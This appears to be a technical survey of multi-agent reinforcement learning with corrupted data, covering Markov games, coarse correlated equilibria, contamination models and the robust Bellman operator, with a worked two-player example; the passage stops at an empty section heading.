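# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with adversarially contaminated transitions: how far the guarantees bound the damage

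## Markov games, equilibria and policy optimisation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers, or agents, learn to act in a shared environment. Each agent receives its own rewards, which depend on what the other agents do. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, list applications including poker, Diplomacy, robotics, traffic and cybersecurity. The agents learn from transitions, each consisting of a state, the actions the agents took in it, and the state that followed. Researchers have begun to ask which guarantees about the learned behaviour still hold when an adversary controls a small share of the transitions. Their answers build on an older theory of games with uncontaminated transitions.

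### The model

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. In its episodic form, $m$ agents play for $H$ steps in an environment with $S$ states. At step $h$, all agents see the current state $s$ and then choose their actions simultaneously, with agent $i$ picking one of its $A_i$ actions. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ determines a reward $r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$ for each agent, usually between 0 and 1, and the environment draws the next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. The model reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning when there is only one agent, and to a one-step game such as rock-paper-scissors when there is only one step. The agents' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers both cooperation and conflict (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *V-Learning*). In the two-player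 zero-sum case, one player's reward is the negative of the other's.

A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes each action in each state at each step. More general policies may also depend on the history of play. If the agents randomise independently, their joint policy is a product policy. If they act on a shared random signal, as drivers do when they obey a traffic light, the joint policy is a correlated policy.

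The value $V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)$ is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$, when everyone follows $\pi$. The Q function $Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the same quantity with the joint action at step $h$ fixed to $\mathbf{a}$:

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_{i,t}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_{i,t}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, s_h = s, \mathbf{a}_h = \mathbf{a}\Big].$$

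The Bellman equation links the two. A joint action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to, and a state is worth the average of its joint actions under the policy:

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s'), \qquad V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi_h(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

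No rewards follow the last step, so $V^{\pi}_{i,H+1} = 0$, and one can compute every value by working backwards from there. The transition law enters only through the sum over $s'$, and an error in that law at one step passes into the values of all earlier steps.

### A two-player example

A small zero-sum game illustrates most of the theory. In the start state, the row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left or right. Their joint action leads to a good state with the probability given in the table, and otherwise to a bad state. The good state is worth 1 to the row player and the bad state 0. The row player tries to maximise this value and the column player tries to minimise it.

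| Probability of the good state | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bottom | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first step has no reward, so the Bellman equation gives $Q_1(\text{start}, a, b) = P(\text{good} \mid a, b) \times 1 + P(\text{bad} \mid a, b) \times 0$. The table of probabilities $P(\text{good} \mid a, b)$ is therefore also the table of payoffs, and changing one of these probabilities changes the corresponding payoff by the same amount.

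No pair of fixed actions is stable here. If the row player picks top, the column player prefers right, but the row player then prefers bottom, the column player then prefers left, and the row player goes back to top. Both therefore have to randomise. If the row player picks top with probability $p$, the chance of the good state is $0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$ against left and $0.3p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.3p$ against right. The column player will choose whichever is smaller, and the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $p = 0.4$, which makes both 0.48. If the column player picks left with probability $q$, the chance is $0.3 + 0.6q$ against top and $0.6 - 0.4q$ against bottom. These are equal at $q = 0.3$, where both are again 0.48. The value of the game is therefore 0.48. The row player can secure at least this chance against any opponent by mixing top and bottom as (0.4,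 0.6), and the column player can keep it from exceeding 0.48 by mixing left and right as (0.3, 0.7).

### Equilibria and the equilibrium gap

With one agent, a learned policy $\pi$ can be scored by how far its value falls short of the best policy's, $V^{\star} - V^{\pi}$. With several agents no such $V^{\star}$ exists, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Yorulmaz and colleagues give this as the reason an equilibrium must replace the optimum.

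The single-agent score does survive in a local form. Hold everyone's policy fixed except that of agent $i$. This agent now faces an ordinary one-agent problem, whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the other agents' actions, and in that problem there is a best policy, the best response. Write $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}$ for its value, where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents other than $i$. The equilibrium gap is the largest amount that any agent could gain by switching to its best response:

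$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{i} \big[ V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s_1) - V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s_1) \big].$$

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy with gap zero. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is any joint policy, correlated or not, with gap zero. A policy whose gap is at most $\eta$ is an $\eta$-approximate equilibrium, though many papers write ε instead of $\eta$. In two-player zero-sum games, authors often add the two players' possible gains instead of taking the larger one, which changes the gap by at most a factor of two.

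Two other measures work badly. The first compares the achieved value with the value of the game. If the row player in the example uses its equilibrium mix (0.4, 0.6) while the column player always chooses left, the good state comes up with probability exactly 0.48, which is the value of the game, so this measure shows no error. Yet the row player could get 0.9 by switching to top, so the gap is 0.42. The second measure is distance from the equilibrium policies. Orabona (2019) notes in the textbook *Online Learning* that this distance can shrink arbitrarily slowly even in well-behaved problems. There may also be no single equilibrium to measure from. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, but those of other games may not. Using a gap avoids having to decide which equilibrium the agents should have found.

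The CCE is popular mostly because Nash equilibria are hard to find. Outside special cases, finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a whole class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient algorithm, even in one-step games. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) notes that the number of samples needed can also grow exponentially with the number of players. Finding a CCE avoids both problems in games with finitely many states and actions. However, a CCE gives a weaker guarantee, because it only rules out gains from deviations that an agent commits to before learning anything about the shared signal. An agent that has seen the action the signal assigns to it may still prefer another. Correlated equilibrium, a stricter notion, rules this out. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

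### Policy optimisation and exponential weights

Policy optimisation is a search for good policies by many small changes. Each agent starts from some policy, often the uniform one, finds out how well each of its actions does against the others' current behaviour, moves a little probability towards the better ones, and repeats. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, write one such change as

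$$\pi_i^{t+1}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_{p} \Big\{ \langle p, \bar{Q}_i^{t}(s,\cdot) \rangle - \tfrac{1}{2\beta} \big\| p - \pi_i^{t}(\cdot \mid s) \big\|^2 \Big\},$$

where $\bar{Q}_i^{t}(s,a_i)$ is agent $i$'s Q function averaged over the other agents' actions. The first term favours actions with high values. The second is a charge for moving away from the old policy, and a small step size $\beta$ makes it a heavy one.

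If relative entropy, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a) \ln \tfrac{p(a)}{\pi_i^t(a \mid s)}$, replaces the squared distance, the maximisation has an explicit solution, the exponential-weights update:

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_i^{t}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta \bar{Q}_i^{t}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_i^{t}(a' \mid s)\, e^{\beta \bar{Q}_i^{t}(s,a')}}.$$

In the example, let both players start at (0.5, 0.5) and take $\beta = 0.5$. Top is worth 0.6 to the row player and bottom 0.4, so after one update the row player's mix is about (0.525, 0.475). The column player's expected loss is now 0.55 from left and 0.45 from right, so it shifts weight away from left and moves to about (0.488, 0.512). This brings the column player closer to its equilibrium mix, but the row player has moved further from its own and will keep shifting weight to top until the column player puts less than 0.3 on left. The two policies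 circle the equilibrium, while their average over the rounds settles down. The standard guarantees for exponential weights in zero-sum games concern this average, as Ding and colleagues note.

### From low regret to equilibrium

The quantity behind these guarantees is regret. Suppose the agents play a one-step game $T$ times, using mixed actions $x_t = (x_{1,t}, \dots, x_{m,t})$ in round $t$, and let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff. Its regret is the amount by which the best single action in hindsight would have beaten what it actually did:

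$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u_i(a_i, x_{-i,t}) - u_i(x_t) \big].$$

With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, exponential weights satisfies Orabona's bound $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) \le \sqrt{2T \ln A_i}$ whatever the other agents do, even if they are hostile. Regret per round therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The step from there to a CCE takes one line, which Kandasamy, in *Learning in Games*, a set of lecture slides, presents as little more than plugging in definitions. Let $\bar{x}$ be the joint policy that draws one of the $T$ rounds at random and has everybody play as they did in that round. For any agent $i$ and any alternative action $a_i$,

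$$u_i(a_i, \bar{x}_{-i}) - u_i(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u_i(a_i, x_{-i,t}) - u_i(x_t) \big] \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the gain from deviating, so the gap of $\bar{x}$ is at most the largest average regret. All agents must share the same draw of the round, which creates the correlation.

In a two-player zero-sum game the players can do without the common draw. Let $M$ be the payoff matrix, $x_t$ and $y_t$ the two players' mixes, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ their separate averages. Then

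$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} = T \max_x x^{\top} M \bar{y} - \sum_t x_t^{\top} M y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{col}} = \sum_t x_t^{\top} M y_t - T \min_y \bar{x}^{\top} M y.$$

Adding the two cancels the middle sums and leaves

$$\max_x x^{\top} M \bar{y} - \min_y \bar{x}^{\top} M y = \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{row}} + \mathrm{Reg}_{\text{col}}}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the two players' possible gains from deviating, so $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ is an approximate Nash equilibrium. For the two-by-two example, Orabona's bound guarantees that this sum is below 0.01 after about 55,500 rounds, even in the worst case.

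The argument does not carry over directly to games with several steps, because a deviating agent changes which states come up later, and the distribution of those states also depends on opponents whose policies keep changing. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) describes low regret over whole policies as computationally and statistically intractable in Markov games. The usual workaround is to treat each state at each step as a small one-step game, with the current Q estimates as its payoffs, and to run a separate low-regret learner in each. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) contains a proof that, in the two-player zero-sum case, the averaged policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium if a suitably weighted regret is low in every state, with factors of $H$ and $H^2$ in the bound. The Q estimates should change slowly.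 A standard choice is to move them a fraction $(H+1)/(H+t)$ of the way to their new targets in iteration $t$. In the paper's test on a two-step game, replacing them outright each time appeared to slow convergence considerably.

When the agents can evaluate their actions exactly, specialised versions converge faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, reach a CCE at a rate of order $\log T / T$. When the agents learn from samples, the best possible rate is $1/\sqrt{T}$.

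### Three ways of getting data

In practice nobody hands the agents their transition probabilities, and how hard these are to estimate depends on where the data come from.

A simulator, or generative model, gives the learner the most freedom in collecting data. The learner chooses any state, step and joint action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the corresponding distribution. In the example, a thousand queries at (top, left) would estimate the 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.01, and the other three cells would each need as many queries. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) gives the smallest achievable number of samples for an ordinary Markov game as being of order $H^4 S \sum_i A_i / \eta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, not their product. Ten agents with ten actions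 each have ten billion joint actions but only a hundred individual ones, so a method that had to try every joint action would be impractical.

In live play the agents learn from the episodes they themselves produce, so they can reach a state only by playing their way to it, which may take long, deliberate exploration. Each learner's environment also keeps changing as the others learn. Jin and colleagues' V-learning handles both difficulties with agents that each observe only the state and their own actions and rewards. It finds an $\eta$-approximate CCE in roughly $H^5 S A / \eta^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any one agent has, against a lower bound of $H^3 S A / \eta^2$. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) points out that the agents need shared random bits only after learning, to play the resulting CCE.

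The third possibility is a fixed dataset of $K$ previously recorded episodes, played under policies the learner did not choose. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, motivate this setting with driving and healthcare, where good simulators are often missing. The dataset may lack information the learner needs. If the recorded players in the example never chose bottom and right together, no amount of data on the other three cells will reveal the 0.6, and without it the learner cannot work out either player's mix. The learner also cannot go back to the environment to check a doubtful record.

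## What the adversary may change

In work on Markov games, "contamination" refers to two different problems. In one, an adversary alters the data the agents learn from, and the agents then play in the true environment. In the other, the data are sound, but the environment departs from its model once the agents start to play. A guarantee for one problem does not automatically hold for the other. Definitions also differ in how freely the adversary can choose its targets. Depending on this freedom, 10% contamination in the two-player example above can produce an equilibrium gap of 0.03 or 0.30.

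### Random mixtures and chosen replacements

The oldest definition comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who published it in 1964. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean records. Under Huber contamination the learner receives independent records from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

where the adversary may pick any distribution $Q$. It is as if somebody tossed a biased coin for each record and took the record from $Q$ whenever the coin came up tails. The adversary has to settle on $Q$ before any data exist, and has no say in which genuine records drop out. The number of false records is random. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, it averages $\varepsilon N$ among $N$ records but has no cap. With 1,000 records and ε = 10%, it will usually lie between 80 and 120.

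Strong contamination gives the adversary more power. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an adversary that reads all $N$ clean records, picks any $\varepsilon N$ of them, and replaces them with whatever it likes. The learner does not know which records are false. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes that this adversary can imitate weaker ones. It can imitate an adversary that only adds records by overwriting genuine ones at random, and one that only deletes records by overwriting its chosen records with blanks.

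The example shows how much the choice of targets matters. Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 records of the first step, 250 for each joint action. Of the 250 records for (bottom, right), 150 lead to the good state, which gives the correct estimate of 0.6. A replacement adversary with ε = 10% may change 100 records. If all 100 are for (bottom, right), it controls 40% of the records for that joint action and can turn 100 of the 150 good outcomes into bad ones, which lowers the estimate to 50/250 = 0.2.

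| Probability of the good state, as the learner sees it | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bottom | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this table, top beats bottom against either column, so a learner that treats the data as clean has the row player choose top. The column player's best reply is the right column. In the true game, this pair gives the row player 0.3, and switching to bottom would give 0.6. The column player cannot gain by switching, so the equilibrium gap is 0.3. The adversary did not need its full budget, because top beats bottom once the estimate in the altered cell falls below 0.3, and 76 altered records are enough for that.

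A Huber adversary with the same ε does less harm. About 900 genuine records remain, 225 of them in the (bottom, right) cell, and 135 of those are good. If all 100 false records are bad outcomes for this cell, its estimated rate of good outcomes is 135/325, or about 0.42. The learner's equilibrium mixed strategies shift, and the gap in the true game is about 0.12.

In two further variants, the adversary can falsify only next states, and it corrupts randomly chosen transitions within a cell. One variant limits it to 10% of the transitions in each cell, while the other limits it to 10% on average, so it can concentrate on one cell. The next table compares all four variants for an attack on (bottom, right), ignoring sampling error.

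| What 10% allows | The cell reads | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of each cell, struck at random | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Huber mixture, with all false records in this cell | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10% on average, so 40% of this cell, struck at random | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Any 10% of the records, so 40% of this cell, chosen by outcome | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The adversary in the top row could also attack the other three cells, but even the worst combination brings the gap to only about 0.08. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the corresponding models for regression. Huber contamination and the 10%-on-average model both allow everything the per-cell limit allows, but the paper finds that each also allows some contamination that the other does not.

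The replacement attack would do the same damage on average if the adversary could not read the data. Knowing only the true probabilities, the adversary could arrange for two in three good outcomes of (bottom, right) to be recorded as bad, and the cell would again average 0.2. Statisticians call this total-variation contamination: the adversary may move up to ε of the probability from any outcomes to any others. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that this model is strictly stronger than Huber's, and *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that strong contamination covers total-variation contamination. Huber's adversary is weaker because it cannot remove genuine records of a chosen kind.

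Whether seeing the data helps an adversary depends on the task. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, for a given kind of corruption, adversaries that see the sample and those that do not are equally powerful in a broad sense, though the learner may need more samples against one that sees it. Canonne and colleagues report no such difference for estimating the mean of a Gaussian, but they find that for testing whether the mean is zero in very high dimensions, an adversary that sees the data raises the required number of samples by a factor of roughly 1/ε. They suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence in such cases. Learning transition probabilities is closer to estimation than to testing, so secrecy would probably help little here.

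Papers use the names of these models inconsistently. Nika and colleagues' 2024 paper on two-player zero-sum games says it uses the Huber model, but its formal assumption lets the adversary inspect the records and replace any $\varepsilon N$ of them, which is strong contamination. Upper bounds on the damage proved against this adversary also cover the Huber adversary, apart from a small allowance for the random number of false records. Lower bounds do not transfer in that direction, because an attack that depends on choosing which records to replace may be impossible for an adversary who can only mix in a distribution $Q$. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of assumption and calls it strong contamination.

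*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses a genuine Huber mixture for a single agent. At each step, independently and with probability ε, the agent sees an arbitrary number instead of its true reward. The adversary may choose that number based on the history, the state and the action, but cannot influence which rewards are replaced or change the next state.

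### Clean and corrupted covariates

In a record of play, the state and joint action are the covariates, or inputs to a regression, and the rewards and next state are the responses, or outputs. The adversary may falsify only the rewards and next state when the covariates are clean, but may rewrite the whole record when they are corrupted. Nika and colleagues treat both cases, with different estimators.

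Clean covariates allow the learner to trust its counts. If a cell holds a share $w$ of the data and the learner knows ε, it also knows that at most a fraction

$$\min\{1, \varepsilon / w\}$$

of the cell is false. For ε = 10% this is 40% of a cell with a quarter of the data and two thirds of a cell with 15%. In a cell with less than 20% the false records can be in the majority, and in one with 10% or less there may be no honest record left. Rare joint actions are therefore the cheapest targets, and the lower-bound proof of Nika and colleagues has the adversary spend its whole budget on the rarest one.

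An adversary that can rewrite whole records can also change how often each joint action appears in the data. Say the recorded players chose (bottom, right) in only 80 of the 1,000 episodes. An adversary with 100 replacements could relabel all 80 as other joint actions, leaving the learner with no data on that cell. It could also invent records for a joint action that nobody took, so that the dataset appeared to cover it. With clean covariates, the 80 records would keep their labels but could have forged outcomes. They would be just as useless for estimating the 0.6, but a learner that compared their count with ε could detect that they were unreliable. A result for corrupted covariates therefore has to specify whether its coverage condition applies to the data before or after the attack.

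Clean covariates can help in another way, but probably not in Markov games. In the linear regression that Diakonikolas and colleagues study, the error shrinks to zero as the data grow, even if an adversary falsifies up to a fixed share ε of the responses at each covariate value. Under Huber contamination, an error proportional to ε remains. Their estimator relies on records with very large covariates, whose responses carry more information about the unknown slope than a false response can hide. They also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can make the error vanish in this way. A cell in a finite game has no such extreme records. If (bottom, right) reads 0.54, the truth might be 0.54 with no corruption, or 0.6 with 10% of the outcomes switched to bad, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. Linear Markov games, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known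 feature vector, also lack extreme records because they limit the length of that vector to 1.

### Counting by record or by episode

The example has one recorded choice per episode, so corrupting a fraction ε of records is the same as corrupting a fraction ε of episodes. The two differ in longer games. $K$ episodes of $H$ steps give $HK$ records, with $K$ records for each step. An adversary that may replace $\varepsilon HK$ records can concentrate them in one step and control a fraction $\varepsilon H of that step's records. With ten steps and ε = 10%, it can falsify every record of one step, which also distorts the values of all earlier steps. Changing one record per episode also lets it corrupt every episode in the dataset.

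If ε counts episodes, the adversary may rewrite $\varepsilon K$ of them from beginning to end, but at most a share ε of the records at any step can be false. Nika and colleagues (2024) instead count records over the whole dataset, which allows the same total number of false records without that limit at each step. In their 2026 paper, Nika and colleagues define a sample as a pair of episodes with each agent's preference between them, and they also assume in a footnote that the data for each step are at most ε-corrupted. Two bounds with the same ε may therefore apply to adversaries of quite different strength.

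### Corruption during live play

When agents learn from their own episodes, the data arrives during learning, so a definition must also specify what the adversary knows at each moment. One common measure of corruption is a total budget $C$, the number of episodes the adversary may corrupt over the whole learning process. An adversary that may corrupt a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $K$ episodes has $C = \varepsilon K$. A budget of 100 is 10% of 1,000 episodes but 0.01% of a million, so results that hold $C$ fixed as $K$ grows apply to a corrupted fraction that shrinks toward zero.

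Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, consider a single learning agent and an adversary that can corrupt a constant share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes. At every step, the adversary sees the state, action, reward and next state before deciding whether to replace the reward and next state. Its only restriction is that it may do this in at most $\varepsilon K$ of the $K$ episodes. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Lykouris and others, in which the adversary has to choose the rules of an episode before it begins. In that model, a learner can randomise its actions so that the adversary cannot be sure of them when it chooses.

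In the example, suppose the two players use their equilibrium mixes for 1,000 episodes. They will choose (bottom, right) about 420 times and reach the good state in about 252 of these. An adversary with $C = 100$ that can wait for the outcome will corrupt only episodes in which (bottom, right) has just led to the good state. The recorded frequency of the good state after (bottom, right) will then be about 152/420, or 0.36. If the adversary must choose its 100 episodes in advance, the players will choose (bottom, right) in only about 42 of them, and the adversary will turn about 25 good outcomes bad. The recorded frequency will then be about 0.54.

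Unlike a poisoned dataset, live corruption also changes which states and joint actions the learner visits later, because the learner's next policy depends on what it has seen, including false outcomes. Bounds in terms of $C$ have to account for this.

### An environment that departs from its model

Robust Markov games address the second problem. Jiao and Li define it through a nominal transition law $P^0$, for instance that of a simulator, and a contamination level $R$ between 0 and 1. At each step, state and joint action, the actual law may be any member of the set

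$$\big\{ (1-R)\,P^0_h(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{a}) + R\,P' \;:\; P' \text{ any distribution over the states} \big\}.$$

The adversary chooses a separate $P'$ for each combination of step, state and joint action. It may send the agents to states that they could never reach under $P^0$, but it cannot alter the rewards. The limit $R$ applies to each combination separately, so using less contamination in one does not allow more in another. Each agent evaluates a joint policy by its own worst case over the allowed choices of $P'$, so the worst transition law may differ between agents.

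Jiao and Li also credit this model to Huber, and the formula is his mixture, but they apply it to each transition law separately, whereas Huber's model of a dataset applies it to the distribution of whole records. With $R$ = 10%, the chance of the good state after (bottom, right) can lie anywhere from 0.54 to 0.64. In the top row of the comparison table, 0.54 was a wrong estimate of an unchanged game, but here it is the real probability that the players face. This problem remains even if the agents know $P^0$ exactly, so more data cannot remove it.

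The equilibrium gap therefore has a different meaning in each case. For corrupted data, it measures how much agents could gain by deviating in the true game. For the $R$-set, it compares two worst-case values to measure how much an agent could improve its own worst case by changing its policy alone.

ε does not convert into $R$ one for one, because a replacement adversary can replace only good outcomes, whereas the $R$-set always keeps a share $1-R$ of every original probability. In the replacement attack, false records made up 40% of a cell and lowered its reading from 0.6 to 0.2. The $R$-set contains the same change only if $(1-R) \times 0.6 \le 0.2$, which requires $R$ to be at least two thirds.

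### Faulty and hijacked agents

An environment can also seem to change because an agent does not take the action its policy prescribes. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, analyse this for a single agent whose action an adversary replaces with a fixed probability, as when somebody suddenly pushes a robot. They prove that the best policy against this adversary is also the best against the worst model in a certain set, where each model's transitions and rewards are mixtures. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives a sample-efficient algorithm for the same single-agent problem.

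The argument extends to several agents in a few lines. Suppose the agents intend the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, but with probability $R$ a fault replaces agent $j$'s part of it with an action $b$ from some distribution $\sigma(\cdot \mid s)$. The others act as planned. Given the intended joint action, the next state then follows

$$\tilde P_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = (1-R)\,P^0_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) + R \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, P^0_h(s' \mid s, b, \mathbf{a}_{-j}).$$

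The last sum is a distribution over next states, so it can serve as $P'$, and the full transition law lies inside the $R$-set. For the other agents, a teammate or opponent that fails with probability $R$ therefore has the same effect as a contaminated transition.

The immediate rewards need separate treatment, because the $R$-set leaves them alone and a fault does not. Agent $i$'s expected reward changes by

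$$R \Big[ \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, r_{i,h}(s,b,\mathbf{a}_{-j}) - r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) \Big].$$

If faults that occur with probability $R$ can also change rewards, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward changes by at most $R$ per step in either direction, or $HR$ over an episode of $H$ steps. Subtracting $HR$ from a worst-case value for the $R$-set therefore gives a lower bound that holds under these faults. If $k$ agents fail independently, each with probability $R$, the same reasoning holds with $1-(1-R)^k$ in place of $R$. For ten agents that each fail 5% of the time, this probability is already about 0.40.

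Protection against the whole $R$-set is usually more than faults require, because a failing agent can lead only to states that its other actions could have reached. Suppose the column player's action in the example fails 10% of the time. If the intended joint action is (bottom, right), the worst failure is for the column player to play left instead. The chance of the good state is then $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, while the $R$-set allows it to be as low as 0.54.

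If the fault occurs during data collection, its effect depends on which action is logged. If the log contains the action the agent actually took, every record is correct, and the fault only changes how often each joint action occurs. If the log contains the intended action, some next states result from a different joint action from the one logged. The covariates then correctly describe the agents' intentions, but the responses in each cell are a mixture in which at most a share $R$ are false.

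Other kinds of interference do not fit into the $R$-set. Tessler and colleagues also consider an adversary that always adds a small disturbance to the action. If a robot's movements are deterministic, even a slight push can lead to a next state that had probability zero before, so that the new transition law has no overlap with the original. An adversary that permanently takes over an agent is also outside the set, unless $R$ is 1. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, allowing an attacker to control any group of up to $k$ out of $n$ agents once the policies are in use, and defines a separate equilibrium notion for it.

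*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains cooperative agents against well-timed faults. One learner, the Switcher, decides in each state whether an agent should fail and which one. A second, the Adversary, then picks the failing agent's action, either at random or to do the most harm. The Switcher is penalized for each intervention or limited to a fixed number of them, but there is no cap on the probability that it intervenes in any single state. In the two-player example, it could wait for (bottom, right) and replace right with left every time, which would reduce the chance of the good state to 0.2. A policy that is safe for $R$ = 10% has no guarantee against that, even if such faults are rare over the whole episode.

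## The robust Bellman operator

### Worst-case values and rectangularity

If the environment may depart from its model, the value of a policy under the nominal law $P^0$ no longer tells the agents what they will get. Jiao and Li therefore value a joint policy by its worst case over the $R$-set. Agent $i$'s robust value is

$$V^{\pi,R}_{i,h}(s) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}^R(P^0)} V^{\pi,P}_{i,h}(s),$$

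where $\mathcal{U}^R(P^0)$ is the $R$-set and $V^{\pi,P}_{i,h}$ is the ordinary value when transitions follow $P$. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, describe the worst case as the work of an extra player, nature, who plays against each agent separately.

The infimum is taken over complete transition laws. It is manageable because of rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choices are independent across steps, states and joint actions. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires independence only across states and lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

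Without rectangularity, a backward calculation that takes the worst law at each step can underestimate the worst-case value. Consider a ten-step game in which an agent earns 1 per step in a good state, where it stays under $P^0$, and nothing in a bad state, which has no exit. Each time the adversary interferes, it can send the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability $R = 0.1$. If it may interfere after every step, the value falls to $1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^9 \approx 6.51$. If it may interfere only once, it does the most harm after the first step, and the value is $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. The backward calculation gives 6.51 in both cases because it does not record whether the adversary has already interfered.

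*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for an arbitrary set of laws, the solution of the backward equation in general differs from the true worst-case value. It also cites a proof that computing the worst-case value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets that are not s-rectangular.

### The closed form

Write $[P^0_h V](s,\mathbf{a})$ for the average of $V$ over next states drawn from $P^0_h(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{a})$. For the $R$-set, the worst one-step law is easy to find. The adversary controls only the share $R$, and it does the most harm by putting all of it on the next state with the lowest value:

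$$\inf_{P'} \Big\{ (1-R)\,[P^0_h V](s,\mathbf{a}) + R \sum_{s'} P'(s')\,V(s') \Big\} = (1-R)\,[P^0_h V](s,\mathbf{a}) + R \min_{s'} V(s').$$

Jiao and Li's robust Bellman equation follows:

$$V^{\pi,R}_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s)} \Big[ r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + (1-R)\,[P^0_h V^{\pi,R}_{i,h+1}](s,\mathbf{a}) + R \min_{s'} V^{\pi,R}_{i,h+1}(s') \Big].$$

The robust Bellman operator is the map from $V_{i,h+1}$ to $V_{i,h}$ on the right-hand side. Backward induction from the last step shows that it computes the infimum over complete laws. Under any law in the set, the value at step $h+1$ is at least the robust value, and the law at step $h$ gives at least the one-step minimum, so the right-hand side is a lower bound on the value at step $h$. The adversary attains this bound by using the worst one-step law everywhere, which rectangularity permits.

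At each step, the adversary targets the same state regardless of the agents' current state and the actions they have just taken. This agrees with a general result in *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) that, for any fixed policy, at least one worst-case law is an extreme point of the uncertainty set. The extreme points of the $R$-set are the laws in which each $P'$ puts all its weight on one state.

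### Contraction in discounted games

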